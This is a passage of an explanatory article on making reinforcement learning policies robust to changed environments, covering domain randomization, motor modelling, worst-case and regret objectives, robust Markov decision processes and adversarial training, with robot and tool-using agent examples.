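# Making reinforcement learning policies robust to changed environments: broader training and methods that avoid retraining

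## How a changed environment breaks a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for the results, and adjusting its behaviour to raise that score. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game players and, more recently, language models that operate software. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the program observes to what it does. A policy that works well in its training environment often fails in a slightly different one, for instance when a robot carries a heavier load or a software tool starts to return errors. Some researchers address this by training the policy across the changes they expect. Others look for ways to adapt, correct or test a trained policy without retraining it for each change.

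### States, actions, reward and return

A common test case is a simulated one-legged robot. In Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a public test environment, the robot has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined by three motorised hinges, and must hop forward. The state is a full description of the robot at one moment, given by the positions and velocities of its body parts. The policy receives eleven numbers from the state: the height and angle of the torso, three joint angles and six velocities. An action is a set of three torques, one per hinge. Every 0.008 seconds, the policy chooses an action, the simulator computes the next state, and the robot earns one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for motor effort. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. It ends early if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians,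 so a robot that falls earns no further reward.

The dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each next state after an action in the current state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The value function gives a policy's expected return from a given state onward.

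Mass and friction are not among the hopper's eleven numbers, yet they shape everything that happens to it. A convenient way to handle such quantities is to treat the environment as a family, with one member for each setting of its environment parameters ξ. In the notation of Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, the parameters fix the dynamics $P_\xi$, the reward $r_\xi$ and the distribution of starting states $\mu_\xi$. The expected return of a policy π over T steps then depends on both the policy and the environment:

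$$J(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r_\xi(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad s_0\sim\mu_\xi,\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P_\xi(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Ordinary training picks one setting ξ₀, the nominal environment, and searches for the policy with the highest $J(\pi,\xi_0)$.

### A heavier hopper

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) used a standard algorithm to train three hopper policies, each at a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9), and then ran each policy across a range of masses. Even slight departures from the training mass made the robot fall over when it tried to move forward, and none of the policies succeeded across the whole range.

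In a second experiment they varied four parameters together: torso mass (3 to 9), ground friction (1.5 to 2.5), joint damping and joint inertia. On their hopper, a return above 2,500 roughly means moving forward for a whole episode without falling. The policy trained at the midpoint of the ranges averaged 1,710 over a grid of settings. A tenth of its results exceeded 3,272, but half were below 1,323. A single policy of the same kind, trained on the full range of settings, averaged 3,224. The altered hoppers could therefore be controlled, and the first policy did poorly because of how it was trained. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports the same pattern on several simulated robots, where conventionally trained policies earned significantly lower rewards when the test friction differed from the training friction.

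### Why closeness does not help

Training a policy to be best at mass 6 does not ensure that it will be nearly best at mass 6.5. At an optimum, small changes to the policy's weights no longer raise the return $J(\pi,\xi_0)$, but this condition does not limit how the return changes with ξ. Two policies with the same return at ξ₀ are therefore equally good under the training objective, even if one of them collapses at slightly higher mass.

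Optimisation can even favour a fragile policy over a robust one. Suppose the hopper's foot grips the ground as long as its sideways push stays below the friction coefficient times the load on the foot. Forward speed earns reward, so pushing harder earns more until the foot slips. The best policy at a friction coefficient of 2.0 may push close to the limit, and the same push would slip at 1.5. Random starting states and the policy's own exploratory noise already require a small safety margin, but a larger one would slow the hopper and earn nothing in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the brittleness to deep networks' ability to exploit any regularity in a simulator. Muratore and colleagues note that simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy trained in one may issue motor commands too weak to get a real robot moving at all.

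Errors then compound. He and Xu (2026) point out in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that a mistake in a control loop changes what the policy observes next. For example, a heavier hopper lands slightly lower after its first hop. From there it can drift into states that were rare or absent in training, where training has done little or nothing to shape the policy's output. If the hopper falls, the episode ends.

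The simulation lemma, a classical result that He and Xu mention, limits the damage, but only weakly. It relates errors in the dynamics to errors in value. One common form assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, after any state and action, the two environments' probabilities for any set of next states differ by at most ε. The discounted return of a fixed policy then differs between the environments by at most γε/(1−γ)², which is 9,900ε at γ = 0.99. No discounted return can exceed 100 at that γ, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.01. For the hopper, ε is 1, because its simulator is deterministic and a heavier torso makes the same state and torques lead to a different next state.

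Neural networks did not create the problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, already warned that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which in practice people often estimate poorly. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for the combination of states, actions, dynamics and reward described above.)

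### Where a change enters

A perturbation is any change to the environment's observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, timing or starting states. The table gives a physical and a software example of each. In the software examples, the agent is a language model that completes tasks by calling tools, which are programs that search, send mail or query a database.

| Where it enters | What changes | Physical example | Software example |
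|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | The policy receives a distorted reading of the state | A tilt sensor has a constant offset | A user's typo ends up in the name of the tool that the agent calls |
| Actions | The chosen action is not the one the environment carries out | Every motor adds a fixed amount to its commanded torque | Two servers offer different tools under one name |
| Dynamics | The same state and action lead somewhere else | The torso is heavier or the ground more slippery | A call returns a rate-limit error in place of a result |
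| Reward | The same outcome earns a different score | The operator raises the charge for motor effort | A provider raises the price of each call |
| Timing | Observations or actions arrive late | Torques take effect 8 milliseconds after the command | A slow tool leaves a program with no time limit waiting forever |
| Starting state | Episodes begin somewhere else | The hopper starts out leaning forward | The agent takes over a file that someone has half edited |

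The software examples for observations, actions, dynamics and timing come from *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which ties each of its 22 perturbation types to a reported bug in a major agent framework or to a published study.

The boundaries are partly conventional. A motor that delivers 80% of its nominal torque looks like an action perturbation, but *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust training methods, classifies it as a dynamics perturbation. The choice makes little mathematical difference. If the environment turns a chosen action $a$ into $\tilde a$ with probability $A(\tilde a\mid s,a)$, the policy faces the altered dynamics $\sum_{\tilde a}A(\tilde a\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde a)$, so any such action perturbation is also a dynamics perturbation.

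Delays are harder for a policy to handle. With a delay of one step, the next state depends on the previous command as well as the current state, so a policy that receives only the current state lacks information it needs. In a test by Chen and colleagues, latency reduced a locomotion policy's score by about two-thirds, because correcting a balancing gait too late leads to a fall.

Unlike the other changes, a changed reward does not normally alter the actions of a frozen policy, one whose weights stay fixed in deployment, because the policy does not take the reward as an input. It alters only what those actions earn. Chen and colleagues therefore perturb rewards only during training. Zhou and colleagues use "reward" for a category that covers misleading tool names and descriptions, including advertised costs and response times. These reach the agent as text, so they are observation perturbations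 in the sense of the table. Accuracy fell by less than 5% under what Zhou and colleagues call observation perturbations but by roughly 40% under their reward category, so the smaller drop does not show that language-model agents tolerate corrupted observations in general.

Other papers classify changes differently. Chen and colleagues have no class for starting states but add one for "semantic" changes, such as new lighting or a relocated goal, which can affect observations, dynamics and reward at once. To help diagnose failures, *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts changes by the stage of a tool call: the tool's interface, the user's request, the returned output and faults at run time. For example, an agent that fills in a wrong argument may have already picked the wrong tool because of an altered name.

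### Four ways to avoid retraining

Retraining means optimising the policy's weights again for reward in the perturbed environment. It can take many simulated episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues used 200 rounds of 240 episodes, or 48,000 in total, for each policy in their four-parameter comparison. They also describe a procedure that collects a few episodes from the target environment, uses them to correct the range of simulated settings, and optimises the policy again. It found a good hopper policy with only 11 target episodes, but it is still retraining because it repeats the optimisation in simulation after each correction.

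**A policy can infer its environment while it acts.** The hopper's sensors don't measure mass, but mass affects how the torso responds to a torque, so a policy that uses its recent observations and actions can respond to a change in mass. He and Xu describe a controller of this type that walked a humanoid robot, Digit, outdoors and handled disturbances with no change to its weights. The controller needed its training in randomized simulation, because if mass is the same in every training episode, inferring it doesn't improve the policy's actions and the policy doesn't learn to do it. This method avoids a new training run for each change but depends on broad training beforehand, so the two responses to changed environments overlap.

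A separate component can correct a trained policy's actions without changing the policy itself. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) does this with a learned model, a network trained to predict the next state and reward. At each step, the method simulates a short way ahead, shifts every predicted state in the direction that lowers its estimated value, and searches for actions that still do well. The method doesn't retrain any network, and the engineer can decide after training how large a disturbance to guard against.

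**A policy's weights can change in deployment without any reward.** A robot outdoors usually has nobody to score its progress, but it can keep learning to predict its next observation, because it sees the actual one a moment later. This learning changes the layers that the policy shares with the predictor. The policy is then no longer frozen, but it isn't retrained in the sense above either, because nothing optimises it for reward.

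**One can evaluate a policy without changing it.** Chen and colleagues train each policy once, freeze it, and run it for 20 episodes in each altered environment. One can also estimate the effect of a change from existing data, without running the policy in the altered environment. Neither method improves the policy, but the result can show whether it needs adapting.

### From noisy simulators to tool-using agents

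Researchers were deliberately varying training environments before deep learning. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators while a controller learned, and achieved what Muratore and colleagues call arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Two years later Jakobi argued that controllers that stay reliable under such noise will transfer however inaccurate the simulation is. In separate, more mathematical work in 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui published dynamic-programming methods for finding the policy with the best return under the worst dynamics in a given set. Randomized simulators spread through robotics from 2017. According to He and Xu, Tobin and colleagues that year trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to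 within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later Peng and colleagues randomized mass, friction, damping and latency, and their policy pushed objects on a real robot with no further training. These later methods change the simulator's parameters directly, whereas the early ones mostly added noise around it. The idea reached language-model agents last, with a few benchmarks that used perturbed tools in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 Zhou and colleagues applied the roboticists' approach to training, replacing an agent's clean examples with perturbed ones.

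## Choosing which perturbations to train on and how widely

The hopper coped with a heavier torso once its training covered the full range of settings. Domain randomization turns this into a general method. For each training episode, the simulator draws the environment parameters ξ at random from a distribution p that the engineer has chosen, and training searches for the policy with the highest average return:

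$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

The engineer has to decide which parameters p covers and how far each one varies, often before the robot has taken a step.

### The procedure, step by step

The engineer starts by listing what could differ between the simulator and the robot. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to trot and gallop. Their list had ten entries: mass, inertia, motor friction, motor strength, the time between control steps, latency, battery voltage, the grip of the feet, and the bias and noise of the tilt sensor. They included some because they are hard to measure and others because they change as batteries drain and motors wear.

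The next step is to measure the robot and use the results to set the simulator's parameters, which engineers call system identification. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur robot apart and measured each part's mass and centre of mass. To measure latency, they sent a motor a brief voltage spike and timed how long the movement took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the low-level motor controller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that ran the policy. Inertia, the resistance to being spun, was too difficult to measure, so they calculated it from each part's shape and mass, assuming uniform density.

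The engineer then sets each parameter's range according to how uncertain its value is. Tan and colleagues varied mass between 80% and 120% of the measured value but inertia between 50% and 150% of its estimate, because that estimate relied on a guess that density was uniform. They varied latency from 0 to 40 milliseconds because the robot's computer could not guarantee consistent timing. For foot friction they used 0.5 to 1.25, the typical range for rubber feet on various carpets.

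Varying related parameters independently can produce a robot that could not exist. A rigid body has three principal moments of inertia, one per axis, and none can exceed the sum of the other two. If the simulator scales each moment separately by 50% to 150%, a body with three equal moments can end up with 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which breaks this rule. It is safer to draw the masses and positions of the parts and calculate the inertia from them. Similarly, the simulator should draw one voltage per robot, not one per motor, because one battery feeds all the motors.

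During training, the simulator draws a new setting at the start of each episode. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) held masses and friction fixed until the episode ended, but varied sensor noise and the time between actions at every step. They drew the mass of each robot arm link from a range between a quarter of its default and four times its default, using a logarithmic scale so that heavier and lighter links were equally likely. A uniform draw from the same range would make a link heavier than its default 80% of the time.

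Finally, the engineer keeps some settings out of training for testing, because testing on draws from p gives little evidence of how the policy will perform on a robot outside it. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested policies on masses 15% to 30% away from the nominal value, while their narrowest training range stopped at 15%.

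### The founding results

In the best-known early success, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector without reinforcement learning, using synthetic images that were varied but not meant to look realistic. They hypothesized that, with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation. A robot using the detector picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials, many of them in clutter.

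Training the detector without stray objects in the images raised its average error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters in training a robot arm to push a puck to a target. A policy trained in one fixed simulator failed all 10 trials on the real arm. With randomization, the same kind of network succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a policy with memory, which can gather information about the dynamics as it acts, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials.

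They then trained further policies with memory, each with one source of variation switched off:

| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 89% | 28 |
| Fixed link masses | 64% | 22 |
| Fixed puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Fixed time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

There were too few trials to rank the bottom two rows, but timing and sensor noise clearly mattered a great deal. An engineer who listed only masses and friction would have left out both.

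### When the motor model is wrong

Peng and colleagues did little calibration, and the robot arm still worked. Walking robots were harder. In Minitaur's standard simulator, motor commands and sensor readings had no delay, and the motor model seemed to be overdamped. The real robot fell over immediately when it ran the first policy trained there.

Tan and colleagues rebuilt the motor model from the physics of an electric motor. The current depends on the applied voltage V, the motor's speed $\dot q$, its resistance R and a constant K:

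$$I=\frac{V-K\dot q}{R}.$$

Torque is proportional to current in an ideal motor, but in a real one it levels off as the current rises, so the simulator used a piecewise-linear curve instead of a straight line. It also delayed the simulated sensor readings by the measured latency.

Tan and colleagues tested whether randomization was enough without a better simulator by training three groups of 100 controllers: one in the standard simulator, one in the same simulator with random pushes, and one in the improved simulator with random pushes. They then ran the three controllers from each group that did best in simulation three times each on the robot. All three groups did well in simulation, but only the third did about as well on the robot. They randomized only pushes in this comparison, not masses or friction. Tan and colleagues argue that the two kinds of randomization are nearly interchangeable,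 and they found similar effects from both, but this experiment does not directly show that randomizing masses or friction would have failed in the standard simulator.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) give more direct evidence in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, drives its 12 joints through springs, which makes the torque hard to predict. They recorded less than four minutes of leg movement and trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and velocities, instead of writing down equations. On movements produced by the trained policies, the network's typical error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model of an ideal motor.

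They put this network inside the simulator and trained on 30 versions of the robot, with link masses varied by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. The resulting policy ran at 1.5 metres per second on the real robot, 25% above its previous record. They repeated the training procedure with the ideal motor model and with a conventional model they had tuned by hand for more than a week. Neither of those policies could take a step without falling.

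The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion* (2024) lists ground contact, along with motors, as a major source of simulator error. It describes work by Choi and colleagues, who simulated ground that gives way, from soft beach sand to asphalt. Their policy did better on similar real terrain than a policy trained on rigid ground.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Good measurements also leave less for randomization to cover, which matters because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Eight parameters at five values each make 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. If the real robot lies in the middle fifth of every range, an independent uniform draw of all eight parameters lands in that region with probability (1/5)⁸, or about 2.6 in a million. A training run of 48,000 episodes, the number used for each hopper policy in the four-parameter comparison, would most likely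 never visit it.

Cutting the list to four parameters gives about 77 visits in the same run. Keeping all eight but measuring them accurately enough that the region fills half of each range gives about 188 visits.

Peng and colleagues' policy worked on a real arm, although by the same reasoning it should have failed. They randomized 95 parameters and trained on roughly a million episodes' worth of experience, but the chance that an episode draws all 95 from the middle fifth of their ranges is about 1 in 10⁶⁶. The policy did not need to practise on a near copy of the real arm, because many parameters barely change the best action, and a policy that can push both a slippery puck and a sticky one can probably push one in between. Only the parameters that call for different behaviour matter, and there may be far fewer of these than the total.

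The arithmetic matters more when the real robot needs behaviour that most other settings do not reward, because training maximises an average and a region with 2.6 millionths of the weight barely affects it.

### What excess width costs

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three sets of ranges on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that weighs about 100 kilograms. The last row gives the error in forward speed, as a root mean square:

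| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link mass (times nominal) | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Motor torque constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay (milliseconds) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–15 |
| Error in forward speed (m/s) | 0.3452 | 0.2013 | 0.2651 |

The wide ranges raised the forward-speed error by about a third over the reference, and the narrow ones raised it by about 70%. The reference figure matches the one Cha and colleagues report for a test with nominal parameters, which might be expected to favor narrow training. They trained in one simulator and tested in another, so extra width may have helped the policy tolerate differences between the two that no listed parameter describes. Sideways and turning speeds hardly changed with the ranges, so the evidence for a best width comes only from forward speed.

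Hamed and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 18 simulated tasks with three algorithms: PPO, which learns only from fresh experience; SAC, which reuses stored experience; and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. They trained each algorithm without randomization and at four levels of coverage, varying mass, damping, motor strength, friction and link length. They then tested on 15 environments with parameters close to the nominal values and on a shifted set of 15 in which every parameter was further from those values.

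The last column uses the training ranges to calculate the share of each level's draws in which all five parameters fall within the test ranges centred on the nominal values, assuming the parameters are drawn independently. A smaller share means that the level spreads its training more thinly.

| Coverage | Mass (times nominal) | Damping (times nominal) | Share near nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 100% |
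| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 15% |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 2.7% |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.16% |

On the nominal-centred tests, narrow randomization often beat no randomization, but widening the ranges further could undo the gain. More surprisingly, broad and extensive training did not consistently beat narrow or moderate training on the shifted tests, although the broad and extensive ranges included all the shifted settings. On a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, narrow training did well even though every shifted setting lay outside its ranges. None of the three algorithms consistently benefited more than the others.

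Including the test settings in training is therefore not enough, at least in simulation. Hamed and colleagues attribute this to a harder learning problem and less experience in each region. They tested only the best run from each set of training seeds, so their results show what a good run can achieve but not how often training goes wrong.

Tan and colleagues had also found that randomized training lowered the average return on the simulated Minitaur, though it made returns steadier across test settings. They concluded that one should randomize only when necessary.

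### Errors outside every range

Some errors remain however wide the ranges are. Cha and colleagues show why by rewriting the robot's equation of motion. Let q be the joint angles, and let M, C, G and $\tau_{\text{contact}}$ describe inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and ground contact, all at their nominal values. Changing the parameters to ξ then has the same effect as adding an extra torque:

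$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)+G(q)+\tau_{\text{contact}}(s)=\tau_{\text{input}}+\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\xi).$$

The simulator's formulas fix the form of $\tau_{\text{DR}}$. For example, raising a joint's damping coefficient by δ adds a torque of $-\delta\dot q$, which is proportional to the joint's velocity. Changing the damping cannot produce a torque that depends on the joint's angle, as a spring would. Real gearboxes and motors also have friction and torque ripple that simple simulators leave out, and some simulators do not let the user change the softness of the ground during training.

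Cha and colleagues propose randomizing the extra torque directly. At the start of each episode, they draw random weights for a small neural network, which maps the robot's current state to a torque of up to 50 newton-metres at each joint and a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. They never train this network, because it serves only to supply a different and possibly complicated error in each episode. Half of the simulated robots run without perturbation, because otherwise the policy does not learn a proper gait.

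A test of the idea added springs to the simulated joints, which none of the policies had trained with, and commanded a speed of 0.8 metres per second. The policy trained with ordinary parameter randomization averaged 0.42 metres per second without the springs and 0.00 with them. The new method, whose random torques depend on the robot's state, slowed from 0.83 to 0.36. A third policy is a fairer comparison, because the first was slow even without the springs. It trained with random torques that did not depend on the state, and it slowed from 0.72 to 0.06. State dependence therefore seems to be what helped, although the new method still lost more than half its speed.

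On an ordinary laboratory floor, all three methods worked about equally well on the real robot. The researchers then fitted different feet that added 3 kilograms each, mounted extra batteries, and had the robot walk on a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Every policy trained with the new method got across, while all those trained with parameter randomization fell and the third method had mixed results.

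Training with random torques needs no recordings from the robot, which is useful where the hardware cannot measure joint torque. Hwangbo and colleagues' learned motor model needs such recordings, but it targets the robot's actual error. With random torques, the engineer also has to choose the range, here set by limits of 50 newton-metres and 80 newtons.

### Correcting the ranges

The way a policy fails often indicates what to change:

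| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The policy works at every simulated setting but fails on the robot | A range is too narrow, a parameter is missing, or the simulator's formulas are wrong |
| Returns are steady across simulated settings but low on average | The ranges are too wide |
| The robot sinks to its feet or cannot lift them | The simulated motors are too strong at high current |
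| The limbs shake, or the robot sways more and more | The simulator leaves out delays |
| Movements oscillate unnaturally during training | The recordings behind a learned motor model cover too few frequencies |

The last three rows come from the experience of Tan and colleagues and of Hwangbo and colleagues. Symptoms can mislead. Minitaur first learned a slow, careful gait in the standard simulator without randomization, probably because the motor model was overdamped, though such a gait may also suggest excessive randomization.

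Several methods adjust the distribution automatically, including some that widen it as the policy improves. He and Xu describe two that use data from the real robot. SimOpt (Chebotar et al., 2019) shifts the distribution until simulated movements match recorded ones. It needs no real-world reward, but it can correct only the parameters that affect the recorded movements. For example, a puck sliding freely on a table slows at a rate that depends on friction but not mass, so recordings of sliding pucks cannot correct a wrong mass. Even if the simulation matched those recordings perfectly, the policy could still fail when it had to push the puck.

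BayRn, which Muratore and colleagues published in 2021, measures the return that the trained policy earns on the robot, then picks another distribution using Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing the next trial from the scores so far. This targets performance directly, but every candidate requires a training run and some real trials. With only a few trials each, a lucky score can make a poor distribution look good until someone repeats the test. Like the procedure that Rajeswaran and colleagues used for the hopper, both methods retrain the policy after each correction.

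DrEureka, a 2024 system, uses a language model to write both the reward function and the randomization ranges. According to He and Xu, its designs match those of human experts, and it trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no hand-tuned solution for comparison. A language model may be able to supply typical friction values for rubber on carpet, but detecting that a particular motor has worn out requires measurement. He and Xu consider it an open question whether such automation can extend to safety-critical choices.

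## Training for the average, the worst case or the least regret

Domain randomization maximises average performance across settings, so a rare setting barely affects the trained policy, even if the policy fails there completely. Other training objectives give such settings more influence, and each can favour a different policy.

### Three objectives and one example

Let Ξ be the set of settings the policy should handle, and let $J^*(\xi)$ be the best return that any policy can achieve in setting ξ. Regret is the gap between $J^*(\xi)$ and a policy's own return. Training can maximise the average return, maximise the lowest return, or minimise the largest regret:

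$$\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big],\qquad \max_\pi\,\min_{\xi\in\Xi}J(\pi,\xi),\qquad \min_\pi\,\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\big[J^*(\xi)-J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

Suppose a robot carries light loads 90% of the time and heavy loads 10% of the time. The best achievable return is 100 with a light load and 60 with a heavy one, and the engineer can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Light load | Heavy load | Average | Lowest return | Largest regret |
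|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | **90** | 0 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 69 | **60** | 30 |
| C | 85 | 45 | 81 | 45 | **15** |

Policy A has the best average but fails with every heavy load. B has the best worst case but scores 30 points lower on nine jobs out of ten. C has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 15 points below the best achievable return.

Only the average depends on how common heavy loads are. C would have the highest average if heavy loads made up between 25% and 50% of the work, and B would if they made up more than 50%. Training for the worst case or the least regret suits an engineer who cannot estimate how common heavy loads will be or cannot accept a failure.

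The worst case may not distinguish between policies if Ξ contains a setting where they all fail. If the engineer adds an overload under which every policy returns 0, all three have the same lowest return. Their regret under the overload is also 0, so C still has the smallest maximum regret. But calculating regret requires a value for $J^*(\xi)$, which usually means training a specialist for each setting or, in algorithms that search for high-regret environments, estimating the regret. The choice of policy can also change with that value. If someone found a policy that returned 150 with light loads, the largest regrets would become 60 for A, 80 for B and 65 for C, so A would have the smallest maximum regret.

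In research papers, "robust" often refers to the worst case. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), which presents six simulated control tasks for comparing methods, defines robust reinforcement learning as learning policies that perform as well as possible in the worst case across a range of adversarial environments.

### Training on the worst fraction

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced, maximises the average return over only the worst fraction ε of episodes, known in finance as conditional value at risk. Lowering ε moves the objective gradually from the average towards the worst case. In the load example, averaging over the worst 50% of jobs favours A, the worst 30% favours C, and the worst 10% favours B.

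In each training round, EPOpt runs one episode in each of many randomly drawn environments, as in ordinary domain randomization. It then ranks the episodes by return and updates the policy using only the worst fraction ε.

With 240 episodes per round and ε = 10%, each update uses 24 episodes and discards the other 216, which makes training less efficient. An episode can also be among the worst tenth because of an unlucky start or random exploration, so the method does not select purely for difficult parameters.

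### Robust Markov decision processes

EPOpt needs a simulator with adjustable parameters. A robust Markov decision process instead describes possible changes directly as a set $\mathcal P$ of dynamics, called the uncertainty set. The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set, which usually contains all dynamics within some distance of the nominal ones.

Most of the theory assumes that the worst dynamics can be chosen separately for each state and action. The choice is often described as a move by an opponent called nature. After each action, nature may pick any distribution over next states from a set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, regardless of what it picked for other states and actions. The standard name for such sets is (s,a)-rectangular, which He, Liu and colleagues (2025) use in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning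 with Online Interaction*.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman update computes the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version replaces that average with the lowest one that nature can produce:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

For example, suppose a step leaves the hopper upright with probability 0.9 and makes it fall with probability 0.1. The upright state is worth 100 and the fallen state is worth 0, so the ordinary average is 90. If the probability of a fall could be as high as 0.2, the robust update uses the worst-case average, 80.

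The separate choices make the problem tractable because the algorithm can solve a small minimisation for each state and action, update the values, and repeat until they converge. If the choices were linked, for example because they all depended on a single unknown mass, the algorithm could not treat each state on its own. For arbitrary sets with such links, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

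The same assumption makes the answer pessimistic. Suppose a delivery robot must climb a ramp and then cross a windy bridge. With a heavy load, it succeeds on the ramp 60% of the time and on the bridge 90% of the time. With a light load, the figures are reversed, so it completes the trip 54% of the time with either load. A rectangular set also allows a heavy load on the ramp and a light one on the bridge, which lowers the success rate for the trip to 36%. A policy trained against this impossible combination may sacrifice return to guard against it.

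It also gains nothing from inferring the load from experience. If the load can change arbitrarily at every step, the robot's behaviour on the ramp gives no information about the load on the bridge, and a policy without memory can be optimal.

He and colleagues point out that an agent that can learn only by acting in the nominal environment may rarely see states that become common after the dynamics change. If reaching such a state takes 30 coin flips that all come up heads, the agent sees it about once in a billion episodes. They measure this mismatch with the supremal visitation ratio and prove that learning can become exponentially hard when the ratio has no upper limit. A simulator that can start the agent in any state avoids the problem.

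### A robust update for continuous control

A robot's state and torques vary continuously, so an algorithm cannot solve a separate minimisation for every combination. *DR-SAC* (distributionally robust soft actor-critic; Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts the robust update to neural networks and to training from a fixed dataset. It extends SAC, which trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value, and gives a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

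Their uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution p whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the nominal distribution $p^0$ is at most δ. This divergence measures how strongly samples from p would count as evidence against $p^0$. In the hopper example, δ = 0.044 allows the probability of a fall to rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

Searching over all such distributions looks impossible, but a mathematical identity reduces the search to a single number β:

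$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_p[V(s')]=\sup_{\beta\ge 0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p^0}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}.$$

The exponential gives extra weight to next states with low value, especially when β is small. In the hopper example, the best β is about 123, and the right-hand side again equals 80.

The formula needs several possible next states for each state and action, but a dataset of continuous measurements normally contains only one. Cui and colleagues therefore generate more with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to produce random samples resembling its data. Solving for β each time is also slow, so they train another network to predict it. In their tests, predicting β kept the robustness of the exact calculation and took less than 2% of its training time.

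In a simulated moon landing with engine power changed by 20%, DR-SAC averaged a return of 240, while every other method fell below 180. When power was reduced by 30%, its return was 9.8 times that of SAC. The ratio is large partly because SAC's return was so low. If DR-SAC's return was still no higher than 240, SAC's was below 25. On a simulated pendulum 20% longer or shorter than in training, the advantage was 35%. DR-SAC took about twice as long to train as SAC, but on the landing task it took 36 minutes, compared with 238 for RFQI, an earlier robust method.

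The proof that the method reaches the optimal robust policy covers only finite sets of actions. KL sets also exclude any outcome with zero probability under the nominal dynamics. The simulated hopper is deterministic, so a KL set of any size around its exact dynamics contains only those dynamics and excludes a heavier hopper. DR-SAC can still have an effect in a deterministic task because its generative network spreads probability over several next states. The network's errors then partly determine which changes the policy learns to resist.

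### Training against a learned adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, or RARL, a second network takes nature's place. It observes the state and applies forces to the robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. If μ is the robot's policy and ν the adversary's, training seeks

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\Big],$$

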